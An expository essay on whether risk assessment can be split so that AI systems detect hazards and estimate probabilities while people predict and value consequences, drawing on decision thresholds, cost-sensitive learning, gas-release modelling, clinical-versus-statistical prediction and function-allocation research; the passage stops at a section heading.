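# Dividing Risk Assessment Between AI Detection and Human Judgement of Consequences

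## The steps of a risk assessment and the two meanings of "consequence"

Risk assessment means finding hazards, estimating how likely and how severe the harm from them would be, and judging whether the risk is acceptable. Chemical plants, carmakers, hospitals and makers of household goods all do it, usually with teams of specialists who follow a published standard. AI systems now take part in this work, and a common proposal is to have them detect warning signs and estimate probabilities while people judge what the harm would mean and decide what to do about it. Whether that division makes sense depends on what the steps of an assessment are, and the word "consequence" covers two of them.

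### Three questions and the usual sequence

Most accounts of risk start from the same short paper. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? The answers fill one line of a table for each scenario, with a description s, a probability p and a measure of damage x. The risk is the whole table:

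R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

They disliked the popular shorthand "risk is probability times consequence" because multiplying makes a rare disaster look the same as a frequent small loss. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing a thousand people and a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of killing one person both come to 0.001 expected deaths a year, yet few people would treat them alike.

Kaplan and Garrick also separated hazard from risk. A hazard is a source of danger, such as the ocean. The risk also depends on the safeguards, so crossing the ocean in a rowboat is much riskier than crossing it in a liner. They counted awareness as a safeguard, since a driver who knows about a hole in the road around the corner runs less risk than one who doesn't. Detecting hazards early reduces risk for the same reason, whether a person or an AI system detects them.

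Standards bodies have turned the three questions into a sequence. *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the international standards organisations ISO and IEC for people who draft safety standards, starts with hazard identification and risk estimation, which together make up "risk analysis". The next step, risk evaluation, is to decide whether the risk is tolerable. If it isn't, the designers decide how to reduce it and repeat the steps.

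Estimating a risk means finding its probability and severity, and evaluating it means comparing the result with what ISO/IEC define as tolerable, a level based on "the current values of society". Kaplan and Garrick argued that no risk is acceptable in isolation, because a rational person takes a risk only for its benefits, and only if no other option offers the same benefits with less risk. In their view, an assessor cannot finish evaluating a risk without knowing the alternatives and their costs.

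### Predicting a consequence and valuing it

The third question, "what are the consequences?", has two meanings. Consequence prediction means working out what would happen if the event occurred, such as how many people would breathe the gas and what injuries they would suffer. This is a question of fact that the event itself would settle. Consequence valuation means judging how bad those outcomes are and what people may give up to avoid them. Measurement cannot settle these judgements, such as whether ten hospital admissions are worse than closing the factory that employs half a town.

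Kaplan and Garrick first combine the two meanings, describing x as the "consequence or evaluation measure" of a scenario, but they separate them later in the paper. Damage stays a physical quantity, and a utility function, which gives a number for how much each level of damage matters, is needed only if someone wants to express the whole risk as one figure. They prefer to show the decision-maker the risks of two designs side by side and ask whether the safer one is worth its extra cost.

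Everyday practice is often less careful. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* notes that engineers frequently express deaths, injuries and ecological damage in money, so that a risk is stated in euros per year. Doing this requires someone to put a price on a death, so the figure includes a value judgement even though it looks like a forecast.

### A gas leak

A chemical release shows how much of the prediction engineers have already given to computers. Under US rules, the owner of a site that stores dangerous chemicals must work out in advance how far an accidental release could hurt people. For toxic gases, EPA's *Offsite Consequence Analysis* (1999), guidance from the US Environmental Protection Agency, reduces the job to one formula:

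D = A₁ × (QR)^A₂

D is the distance in miles that the cloud travels before it thins to a set concentration, the "toxic endpoint". QR is the release rate in pounds per minute, and the two constants depend on the chemical and the surroundings. If 20,000 pounds of sulfur dioxide escape over ten minutes, QR is 2,000. On flat open land the constants are 0.165 and 0.5562, and the cloud reaches about 11 miles. Among buildings or trees, where turbulence dilutes the gas sooner, it reaches about 4.5 miles. A free program, RMP*Comp, does the calculation. The owner then draws a circle of that radius and uses census data to count the residents inside it. EPA's *How must an owner estimate the population when defining off-site impacts?* explains this step.

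*ALOHA*, a program from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, goes further. It estimates how fast a chemical escapes from a tank, puddle or pipeline, how the cloud moves downwind and, for flammable chemicals, how large the fires and explosions would be. It can also report the hazard at a single place, such as a school or a hospital. These programs apply equations from physics and field experiments, so they are not AI in the present sense, but they do automate consequence prediction, and engineers were relying on them in the 1990s.

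The EPA rule also shows that it is possible to predict consequences without estimating likelihood. The owner is not allowed to consider how unlikely the worst case is and does not have to identify a cause for the tank's failure.

The calculation still depends on human choices. ALOHA marks a threat zone wherever the hazard exceeds a "level of concern" that the user specifies. EPA's toxic endpoints are intended to be concentrations that nearly everyone could breathe for up to an hour without serious harm, so somebody had to decide that protecting nearly everyone for an hour was good enough. A stricter endpoint would widen the circle even if the physics stayed the same.

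The forecasts have limits too. According to NOAA, researchers in the experiments behind ALOHA's equations took nearly all their measurements within 0.6 miles of the release and only a few as far out as six miles. The distance in EPA's example, 11 miles, is well beyond that range. The program also ignores how hills steer a cloud, so a local engineer who knows that the valley funnels air towards the school may forecast better than the software, though the engineer is adding a fact about the place and not a value.

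Much of what specialists call judgement of severity is of this sort. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026), a theoretical paper on AI assistance in safety engineering, describes a humanoid robot whose arm moves unexpectedly. The severity is low in a supervised assembly cell, high in a rehabilitation clinic, and critical in the home of a person with dementia who may not respond to a warning. The settings differ mostly in who is nearby and whether they can get out of the way. Siddique thinks people learn to see such differences through long experience of how predictions turn out, and leaves open whether an AI system could acquire the same understanding.

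### Three working methods

**Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)** goes back to a US military standard of 1949. A team lists the ways each part of a product could fail and what would follow from each failure. *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?* (Collier, Gruss and Abrahams) describes how the team then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection, and multiplies the scores into a "risk priority number" that ranks the failures. A high detection score means that existing checks would probably not catch the fault in time. Kaplan and Garrick's complaint about multiplying applies here too, because a failure with severity 10 and occurrence 2 ties with one of severity 2 and occurrence 10 if their detection scores are equal. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) adds that FMEA covers the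 failures of components but not harm that emerges from the behaviour of the whole system.

In a **hazard and operability study (HAZOP)**, a team goes through a plant's design drawings section by section and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to quantities such as flow, pressure and temperature. For "more pressure" in the pipe that feeds a storage tank, for instance, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow, and which safeguards are in place. The guide words help the team consider deviations they might otherwise miss. The result is usually a long table that describes the deviations in words, with few numbers.

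**The car industry's hazard analysis and risk assessment** follows a standard called ISO 26262. Engineers consider a malfunction, such as unintended acceleration, in a particular driving situation and rate exposure, severity and controllability. As *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains, exposure is how often the car is in that situation, severity is how badly people would be hurt, and controllability is how easily the driver or another person at risk could avoid the harm. A lookup table in the standard converts the three ratings into a required safety level, from A up to D, with a class below A for hazards that ordinary quality management can handle. A hazard with the worst rating on all three is assigned level D, but if it were one grade easier to control, it would be assigned C.

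Controllability can greatly affect a hazard's rating. The US road safety regulator NHTSA published an analysis of a generic system that keeps a car centred in its lane. The hazards ranged from level B to level D where the design kept the driver engaged, but all of them were rated D where the driver might have stopped paying attention.

The three methods differ in where they place the value judgement. When an FMEA team rates a failure's severity as 8, it both predicts an outcome and ranks it against other outcomes. In the car industry, the engineers' ratings are mostly forecasts, and the committee that wrote the table decided how much safety effort each combination of ratings deserves.

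### Terms for judging a warning

When a hazard is present, a warning system's alarm is a hit and its silence is a miss. When there is no hazard, an alarm is a false alarm and silence is correct. Making the system more sensitive produces more hits but also more false alarms, so the best setting depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

An alarm's usefulness also depends on the base rate, which is how common the hazard is among the cases examined. Suppose a detector checks 10,000 pipe sections, of which 10 leak. It catches 90% of the leaks and gives a false alarm on 5% of the sound sections. That makes 9 hits, 1 miss and about 500 false alarms, so fewer than 2 alarms in 100 point to a leak. If the same detector were used on a badly corroded network where a tenth of the sections leak, two out of three alarms would point to a leak.

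Many systems give a probability instead of a plain alarm, and the test for these is calibration. When a well-calibrated system gives cases a 10% chance, about one in ten should turn out to be real. Kaplan and Garrick similarly tied probability to frequency. For them, being 0.632 confident of something means being as confident as you would be of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of 1,000. Anyone with good records can check calibration for common events, but the probability of an accident that happens once in ten thousand years has to rest on indirect evidence because nobody can check it directly.

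Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without enough independent checking. A person with this bias will overlook problems the machine fails to detect and approve its incorrect suggestions.

### Watching a system and writing its hazard analysis

AI is used in risk assessment at two different times. Some systems monitor an activity already under way, such as the operation of a pipeline, the care of a patient or traffic on a road, and raise an alarm when they detect a hazard. Their designers decide beforehand what counts as a hazard, and later events show whether the alarm was right, so anyone can count the hits and misses.

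Other systems help to write the hazard analysis before the product or plant goes into use. In November 2023, Collier and colleagues had ChatGPT 3.5 draft FMEA tables for six household products, including window blinds and fire extinguishers. In *Clever Hans in the Loop?*, Iyenghar (2025) had ChatGPT draft analyses for industrial machinery, and experts then corrected them. *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification*, by the German research institute Fraunhofer IIS, describes a tool that drafts a list of hazards for engineers to prune and then makes a first assessment of their severity, exposure and probability. A severity rating is a statement about consequences, so drafting tools already do some of the work that the proposed split would leave to people.

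A drafted analysis is much harder to score than an alarm because no complete list of hazards exists to compare it with. Siddique points out that nobody can verify before deployment that an analysis has found every failure that could lead to harm. Kaplan and Garrick answered the same objection in 1981 by adding a line to the table for "other" scenarios and estimating its probability from the fact that none had happened yet. This method estimates how likely the missing scenarios are without identifying them.

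Automation bias also takes a different form here, in which reviewers of an AI draft tend to check the listed hazards and spend less time looking for missing ones. Siddique estimates that 60 to 70 percent of effort goes into checking, but did not measure it.

### The proposed split as a set of claims

The proposal is that machines should do detection and likelihood estimation, and people should handle consequences and the decision. It bundles together several claims, and any one of them could fail while the others hold:

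- AI systems detect hazards and warning signs better than the people who now do so, at the base rates of real use and on unfamiliar cases as well as familiar ones.
- The probabilities they give are calibrated, including those for rare events.
- People predict consequences better than machines do. The gas models already count against this as a general rule, though it may hold where the forecast turns on local knowledge that no model contains.
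- People should do the valuing. Researchers can test whether human valuations are consistent and well informed, but part of this claim concerns who has the right to decide, and no experiment settles that.
- Probability and consequence come apart cleanly enough for one party to estimate the first without knowing the second.
- People who receive a machine's warning use it well, so that the two together do better than either would alone.

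## When probability and consequence can be judged separately

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, describes a simple situation in which the proposed split works. One party estimates how likely the harm is, another judges how bad each kind of mistake would be, and neither needs the other's answer. But the conditions for this separation are fairly strict, and many real warnings don't meet all of them.

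### The threshold for acting on a warning

Suppose a monitoring system reports a possible leak in a gas pipeline, and the operator can either shut the line down or keep it running. Let p be the probability of a leak. C_FP is the cost of a false positive (shutting down a line that isn't leaking), and C_FN is the cost of a false negative (keeping a leaking line running). Both costs include only what the operator loses by choosing wrongly, so a correct decision has zero cost.

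Shutting down has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and keeping the line running has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Shutting down is therefore cheaper when

p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) gives a general version in which correct decisions can have costs too. Elkan points out that it can be right to act as if something were true when it probably isn't. A bank does this when it blocks a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

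If a needless shutdown costs $50,000 and a missed leak costs $10 million, the threshold for shutting down is 50,000 / 10,050,000, or about 0.5%. The machine can work out p, the probability of a leak, from the sensor data, and people who know the business and its neighbours can settle the two costs before any alarm sounds.

Now suppose that one check in 10,000 coincides with a leak, and that the detector catches 99% of leaks and gives a false alarm on 1% of the other checks. A million checks would come out like this:

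| | Leak | No leak |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 9,999 |
| Silence | 1 | 989,901 |

Only about 1 alarm in 100 is real, but that 1% probability is twice the threshold, so the operator should still shut down. Acting on every alarm would cost about $500 million in needless shutdowns, while ignoring them all would cost $990 million in leaks. This comparison assumes that crews keep responding even though nearly all the alarms are false. Hospital staff, for example, often stop responding to alarms like these.

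If a missed leak would cost $100 million, the threshold falls to about 0.05%. The detector's probabilities stay the same, but a 0.2% chance of a leak, which the operator could ignore before, now justifies a shutdown.

The people who estimate the costs don't need to be very precise either. After an alarm, the probability of a leak is 1%, so shutting down is worthwhile as long as a missed leak costs more than about $5 million. Their estimate of $10 million could be almost double the true cost without changing the decision.

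### Probabilities that are wrong for the place

The rule needs a p that is correct for this pipeline. According to the documentation of scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library, users can calculate the threshold directly from the costs only if the model is calibrated and the data are representative and plentiful. The documentation's example uses costs of 1 and 5 and gives their ratio, 1/5, as the threshold, but Elkan's formula gives 1/6. This error is harmless when one cost is 200 times the other, but it matters more when the costs are close.

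Real leaks are rare, so a developer may train a detector on a collection in which half the examples are leaks. Elkan proves a formula for correcting a probability when the base rate changes. The correction is easiest to follow in odds. When the detector above raises an alarm in the half-and-half collection, the odds of a leak are 99 to 1, a probability of 99%. On the real pipeline, the odds before any alarm are 1 to 9,999. Multiplying the two gives odds of 99 to 9,999, a probability of just under 1%. An operator who relied on the uncorrected 99% would overestimate the chance of a leak about a hundredfold.

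The operator would be right to shut down in either case, but only because leaks on this pipeline are common enough. If leaks occurred in fewer than about 1 in 20,000 checks, the corrected probability for the same alarm would fall below the threshold, while the uncorrected figure would still be 99%. Elkan's correction also assumes that leaks produce the same kinds of sensor readings in both places and differ only in how often they occur.

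Some methods give poor probabilities even at the right base rate. Elkan's example is the naive Bayesian classifier, which treats every clue as independent and so counts overlapping evidence more than once. Its estimates tend to be too close to 0 or 1. Its scores still usually rank cases correctly by risk, and Elkan suggests using past cases to find the score that matches the true threshold.

With rare hazards, there may be too few past cases to do so. If the true rate is 1%, an operator with 100 alarms on file would expect about one real leak. But the chance of finding none is 37% at that rate and 61% at a rate of 0.5%, so finding none would not reliably distinguish the two rates, and the decision depends on which is correct.

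### Costs and options that change with the case

A single threshold assumes that mistakes cost the same every time. In Elkan's card-payment example they don't. The bank loses the whole amount, x dollars, if it approves a fraudulent payment, and earns 2% of x if it approves a legitimate one. Refusing a payment gains the bank $20 if it was fraudulent and loses $20 in customer annoyance if it wasn't. Working through the expected values, the bank should refuse when the probability of fraud exceeds

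(20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x)

This comes to about 40% for a $10 payment, 15% for $100 and 4% for $1,000. The bank can write this rule once and let the machine apply it, because the payment amount is in the data.

A pipeline's costs may depend on facts that aren't in the detector's data. During a cold spell, a shutdown might leave thousands of homes without heating and cost $200,000. The threshold would then be about 2%, so an alarm that is right 1% of the time would no longer justify a shutdown. The split therefore works much better when the machine reports a probability, which the operator can compare with that day's threshold, than when it only turns a light on or off.

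Sometimes the same fact changes both the probability and the consequences of a leak. Building work near a school makes a leak more likely and exposes more people to it. If one team estimates the probability and another applies the average consequences of a leak across the whole network, they will underestimate the risk at that site, even if each does its job correctly. The second team needs to estimate the expected consequences of a leak given this particular alarm, so it must know what set the alarm off.

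The cost of a miss also depends on how well the response works. C_FN is the loss that a shutdown would avert, which may be much less than the total damage from the leak. If enough gas escapes before the valves close that a shutdown averts only half of the $10 million, the threshold rises to 0.99%. This is just above the 0.98% probability after an alarm, so keeping the line running becomes very slightly the better choice. Estimating how much a shutdown would avert is consequence prediction, which the gas models already do in part.

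The response to a warning about a future event can change the event's probability. A crew that replaces a weakened pipe after a warning prevents the burst, and a system that learns from the records may then count the warning as a false alarm.

Operators also usually have more than two options. Suppose an inspector could find out for $2,000 whether there is a leak, quickly enough to prevent the damage. Shutting down immediately after an alarm wastes about $49,500 on average, so sending the inspector is far better. *Analytic Abduction* (Pareschi, 2026) describes a method for analysing disease outbreaks and cyberattacks that includes a similar option to wait. A language model proposes possible causes, experts adjust how the causes interact, and an institution sets the score that an explanation must reach before anyone commits to it. If none reaches it, the decision-makers are given the competing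 explanations and told what evidence would decide between them.

Pareschi recommends a high threshold when the stakes are high, whereas in the pipeline example higher stakes lowered the threshold. The two are consistent because Pareschi has in mind cases where acting on a wrong conclusion is far worse than investigating further. Where the threshold belongs therefore depends on which mistake would be worse, not just on how high the stakes are. An operator can also shut a valve at a 1% probability of a leak without concluding that there is one, while a government that blames the wrong country for a cyberattack has committed itself to a conclusion.

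Pareschi's method can find only the causes in its library and combinations of them. Detectors that learn from past examples have a similar limit. When the pipeline detector gives no alarm, the probability of a leak is about one in a million, but that figure applies only to leaks like those in its data. If the company starts to send hydrogen through the pipe and the steel cracks in a new way, the sensors may miss it, and the figure is then of little use. The people responsible for consequences can't make up for this by raising their estimate of what a missed leak would cost, because the estimate would have to reach nearly $50 billion before a one-in-a-million probability justified a shutdown.

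### Value judgements inside the detector

Many systems report only an alarm, so someone, often the developer, has already chosen the threshold and may not have considered costs. Elkan notes that standard learning methods are designed to maximize the share of correct answers, which amounts to a threshold of 50%. That threshold treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, as if a missed leak cost $50,000.

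When a hazard is rare, designing a detector for accuracy can produce one that never sounds an alarm. On the pipeline, such a detector would be right 99.99% of the time. Elkan reports that C4.5, a well-known program for building decision trees, often cuts its tree back to a single rule that puts every case in the common class.

Anyone who knows an alarm's threshold t can work out the value judgement inside it, because the threshold formula also runs backwards:

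C_FN / C_FP = (1 − t) / t

A vendor who sets the alarm to sound at a 5% probability of a leak has decided that one missed leak is as bad as 19 needless shutdowns, or $950,000 at $50,000 per shutdown. A pipeline owner who puts the cost of a missed leak at $10 million would probably object if they saw this calculation. In *Artificial Intelligence for Risk Analysis and the Risks of AI*, an editorial introducing a journal's special issue, Bier, Borgonovo and colleagues ask how to identify the attitude to risk that an AI tool implies. This calculation does so for simple alarms with calibrated probabilities, but most commercial tools are more complicated.

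Developers can also build the judgement of consequences into the training data. Elkan shows that they can make a program with a 50% threshold behave as if its threshold were 0.5% by keeping only one in 200 of the examples without a leak. Elkan advises against this because it has little effect on several common learning methods, and recommends training on the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards. That also lets the owner see and change the costs.

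In *Alignment of AI Systems' Risk Attitudes, and Four Real-Life Examples*, the engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell (2025) argues more broadly that information should be neutral but decisions can't be, because there is no "right" attitude to risk. In one example, a woman's mammogram and needle biopsy were both negative, although the image was slightly unclear. An AI system recommended a surgical test. She declined it after a second medical opinion, and 25 years later she is free of cancer.

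Paté-Cornell says that the decision turned out to be right, but a good outcome in one patient doesn't show that the advice was bad. The woman's values also differed from the system's, since she was less risk-averse and minded the pain and possible infection of surgery. She also knew more about her own health and family history, which bears on the probability. A person who rejects a machine's advice may well have both kinds of reason, and an observer can't easily tell them apart.

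Attitude to risk matters in the pipeline example too. Measured in dollars, a $10 million loss is 200 times as bad as a $50,000 one, but a small company may see it as much worse than that if it would bankrupt the company. Decision analysts describe this with a utility function U, and Paté-Cornell measures the attitude to risk by the curvature of U, −U″/U′. If −U″/U′ is constant at 1 per $5 million, the larger loss counts as about 640 times as bad as the smaller one, and the threshold falls from 0.5% to 0.16%.

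Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, found that 30 language models ranged from risk-averse to risk-seeking, and that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more cautious. Some of this training improved their investment forecasts, but too much made the forecasts overly cautious. Training in values therefore changed the predictions in this study, whereas the proposed split assumes that a machine's probabilities are free of values.

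### Meehl's formulas and the broken leg

The case for letting a machine estimate likelihoods is older than modern AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared experts' forecasts about people with those of a fixed formula or table. About 20 such comparisons existed at the time. In one, a formula predicted how psychiatric patients would fare after shock therapy markedly better than the hospital's staff did. The formula's inputs were rather vague impressions of the kind the staff formed in their daily work. Using a formula to combine people's observations in this way is nearly the reverse of giving detection to the machine.

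Later research mostly supported Meehl's conclusion. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes Meehl's later summary that no more than 5% of 136 studies found the expert's informal method more accurate. The other studies include ties as well as cases where the formula was more accurate.

Meehl allowed for one exception. Suppose a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but we learn that he has just broken his leg. It would be silly to stick to the formula. Broken legs are too rare to have been in its data, but anyone can see that he will probably stay home. A pipeline operator is in the same position when they learn that a maintenance crew is venting gas beside the sensor that has just raised an alarm.

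Exceptions like this are useful only if people don't make them too often. If operators dismissed half of the alarms on hunches no better than chance, then for every million checks they would save about $250 million in shutdowns but let through leaks costing $495 million.

Meehl's evidence supports half of the proposed split. It favours using a formula to estimate likelihood while a person watches for unusual facts, although a machine with access to the maintenance schedule could catch some of those too. But an unusual fact, such as Meehl's broken leg, changes a probability, so the person watching for it is helping to estimate likelihood, which the proposal assigns to the machine. The comparisons also concerned outcomes that anyone could later check, and so do predictions of consequences. If formulas predict patients' outcomes better than doctors do, they may also be better at predicting how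 badly a leak will injure people, at least where records exist.

An accuracy contest needs a correct answer, so it can't settle who is better at valuing outcomes. Meehl wrote in 1956 that clinicians have special powers because they are organisms like their clients, but that straight prediction was not a good place to show them. Understanding what an outcome would mean to someone could be one of those powers, though the comparisons didn't test it.

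### Prediction and judgement in economics

The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) divide decisions in a way that looks much closer to the proposed split. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, prediction gives information about the state of the world, and judgement means working out how good or bad each action would be in each state. They argue that recent AI has made prediction cheaper. In one of their examples, software reports that a mass in a patient's liver has a 66.6% chance of being benign, a 33.3% chance of being malignant and a 0.1% chance of not being real. Someone still has to work out how good or bad it would be to do a biopsy, or to do nothing, in each case.

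In a simple numerical example of their model, a safe action always yields 6, while a risky action yields either 10 or 0 in each of two equally likely states. Before anyone has thought about the risky action, its two payoffs are equally likely in each state.

- With neither prediction nor judgement, the risky action is worth 5 on average, so the decision-maker plays safe and gets 6.
- Perfect prediction alone still gives 6, because it is no use knowing the state without knowing what the risky action pays in it.
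- Judgement alone gives 7, because one time in four the risky action turns out to be better in both states.
- Prediction and judgement together give 8.

These figures leave out the time that judgement takes in the model. When that time is included, better prediction usually makes judgement more valuable, because people can think through only the situation that has arisen. The exception is when judgement is so quick that they would have thought through both states anyway.

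Agrawal and colleagues assume that only humans can judge and don't test this, which leaves a large gap in the evidence for the split. Their model shows why judgement matters, but not who should do it. Their "judgement" also includes more than values. Working out what a biopsy is worth means predicting its consequences as well as valuing them, and a machine might do the prediction better. The chapter also leaves open whether the best person to judge is the radiologist or someone further along in the patient's care.

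The same chapter says that automation means judgement "can be encoded in machine behavior". When a situation is common, people learn the best action and can program it. When it is so rare or obscure that nobody knows the best action, they can program a safe default. It suggests that human judgement is most useful between these extremes, in situations that a machine can recognise but that are too rare for anyone to have worked out a rule. On a pipeline, the machine might handle familiar sensor faults and shut the line down when the readings make no sense, while people deal with a recognisable but unusual leak near a hospital. This divides the work by how familiar the situation is, and in two of the three cases the machine handles the consequences as well as the probability.

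*Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an earlier working paper by the same economists, argues that judgement is needed where nobody can describe the objective in code. It also shows that people will hand some decisions to machines even when human input would have made those decisions better.

### Letting the machine apply stated preferences

If people can state what they value, a machine can apply those values for them from then on. The pipeline operator needs only two numbers, and the comparison with the threshold takes one line of code. For more complicated choices, *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes a procedure in which a developer collects evidence of how someone treats risk, fits a model to it and uses the model to choose actions. The evidence can be the person's actual choices, their own description of their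 attitude or their ratings of different lotteries. The paper argues that some of these methods are much more reliable and valid than others, so a poor method could produce a precise model of preferences that nobody holds.

Paté-Cornell describes a successful case from sailing. Emirates Team New Zealand won the America's Cup in October 2024 with an AI adviser on board. The owner, the skipper and to some extent the crew had been involved in its design from the beginning, so the system suited its users. Paté-Cornell adds, however, that a skipper's attitude to risk may change during a race. A pipeline company's attitude may also change, for instance after its first serious accident. People therefore have to notice when stated preferences need revising.

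So nobody has to value the consequences at every alarm, and a rule that keeps a person there only to do that may achieve little. The preferences still have to come from somebody. Thoma argues in *Risk imposition by artificial agents* that whether a machine that makes risky choices should be risk-averse depends partly on whether it acts for its users or for designers and regulators. The small company that could go bankrupt would want its alarm set at 0.16%. A regulator responsible for hundreds of pipelines, across which the losses even out, might prefer 0.5% and fewer interruptions to the gas supply. The people who live beside the pipe might want a different figure from either.

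## Theories of how to divide work between people and machines

Engineers were arguing about which tasks to give to machines long before they had AI. They call the question function allocation, and research on it began with air traffic control. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report for the US National Research Council that listed 11 abilities and judged whether people or the machines of the time were better at each. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint the list, which runs roughly as follows:

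| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Noticing faint light or sound | Responding fast and applying force smoothly |
| Recognising patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising | Storing information briefly, then erasing it |
| Remembering a great deal and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
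| Exercising judgement | |

Designers usually read the list as a rule that machines should do whatever they do better and people should do the rest. The proposal to let AI detect hazards while people judge consequences has the same form, but Fitts and his colleagues put detection on the human side. The first two human skills they list are ones that a leak detector now supplies. Machines have also improved greatly at memory and at inductive reasoning, since machine learning infers general rules from examples. Of the human skills on the list, that leaves improvisation and judgement, and the proposed split relies mostly on judgement.

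The report compared people with "present-day machines" and warned that nobody could foresee what later ones would do. In 1962 Fitts went further, arguing that anyone who fully understood how a person performs a task could build a machine to do it as well or better. If so, every human advantage on the list is temporary, and so is any advantage people now have in predicting consequences. Valuing consequences is a partial exception. One reason to leave it to people is that their lives and money are at stake, and that remains true however good the machines become.

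### The four stages of automation

Fitts's list assigns each ability to either people or machines. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens instead split a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each stage to a different level. When selecting an action, for instance, a machine at a low level offers a person several options. At higher levels it recommends one, or acts unless a person vetoes it in time. At the highest level it decides and acts without human input.

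The steps of a risk assessment fit these stages like this:

| Stage | On a gas pipeline | Step of the risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Sensors record pressure and flow | Detection begins |
| Analysing it | Software recognises a possible leak, gives its probability and works out how far the gas would spread | Detection, likelihood estimation, consequence prediction |
| Selecting an action | Someone compares the probability with the threshold | Decision, using a valuation of the consequences |
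| Carrying it out | A valve closes | Response |

Estimating likelihood and predicting consequences belong to the same stage because both involve inferring facts from data. The four stages therefore provide no reason to give one to a machine and the other to a person. The natural dividing line is between analysing and choosing. A designer who followed it might let software estimate both the chance of a gas leak and the number of homes the gas would reach, and leave the shutdown decision to the operator.

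Valuation is not a separate stage, but it provides the standard used in the third. A detector that reports a probability stays within the second stage, whereas a plain alarm does part of the third because it has a built-in threshold.

Parasuraman and colleagues proposed judging a design mainly by how it affects the workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill loss of the people who work with it. The machine's reliability and the risks of a wrong action were secondary criteria. Researchers have since combined the stage and level of automation into a single measure, the degree of automation, and a meta-analysis of experiments has examined how increasing it affects people.

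Some specialists doubt that such frameworks help designers. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a position paper by David Kaber, describe levels of automation as a model of "questionable predictive value" and ask why design guidance still depends on it. Their objection matters more if the stages are used to infer that the proposed split will work than if they are used only to describe it precisely.

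### The practice that people lose

Giving people and machines the work each does best can still leave people unable to do their part. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains how this happens in chemical plants and similar industries. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, often including rare emergencies. Those emergencies become harder to handle because the operator no longer does the routine work that taught them how the plant behaves.

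Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has only monitored a process for a long time may have become a novice again. Experienced operators move a process to a new setting with a few well-timed adjustments, while novices overshoot and have to correct. Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Operators who don't control the plant lose track of its current state. Those who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone responding to a sudden alarm has no time for this. That person also needs more skill than usual, because something is already wrong.

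By this argument, the proposed split puts people's ability to predict consequences most at risk. An engineer learns how gas spreads through a particular valley partly by attending minor leaks there. If a machine handles those leaks, the engineer will have less experience to draw on when a serious one occurs. People's judgement of how much the consequences matter seems less at risk, because they will still care about deaths even if they no longer read gauges, although they may become less aware of how a shutdown affects the homes it cuts off.

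Bainbridge agrees with the proposal on detection. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour, so an automatic alarm has to monitor for rare faults. But then somebody has to notice when the alarm itself isn't working. The pipeline detector misses one leak in a million checks, and a person would have to go through the 989,902 checks that raised no alarm to find it.

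Checking the machine's decisions is also difficult. If a company installs a computer because it decides better than people do, the person supervising it can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. For a detector, the task is impossible only when the warning is given. Months later, an auditor can compare the detector's warnings with what happened, and doesn't need to be quicker or better than the machine.

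Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't possible. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so training also has to include general strategies for unfamiliar problems. The most successful systems, in which people rarely intervene, may need the most spending on training. Bainbridge recommended letting the machine shut the process down where doing so is simple and cheap. On the pipeline, a needless shutdown usually costs far less than a missed leak, so with automatic shutdown the operator's lost skill would no longer matter on an ordinary day. A person would still have to step in during a cold spell, when a shutdown cuts off people's heating.

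The results of the experiments that Bainbridge cites are more mixed than the argument suggests. Johannsen and Rouse found that pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply in abnormal flying conditions but planned more when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because the autopilot freed them to think. Ephrath and Young found that people controlled a single loop better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a cockpit simulator, where the task was more complex. Automation can therefore help or hinder people in the difficult part of a job, and the effect seems to depend partly on how busy they are.

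Fitts's 1951 report had anticipated much of this. De Winter and Dodou point out that it warned that pilots who relied on the autopilot might lose some of their skill at flying by hand. It also urged "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor a complex machine and take over when it broke down, and recommended giving them active roles. Designers who used the list as a simple rule ignored advice in the same report.

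### Whether a task can be handed over on its own

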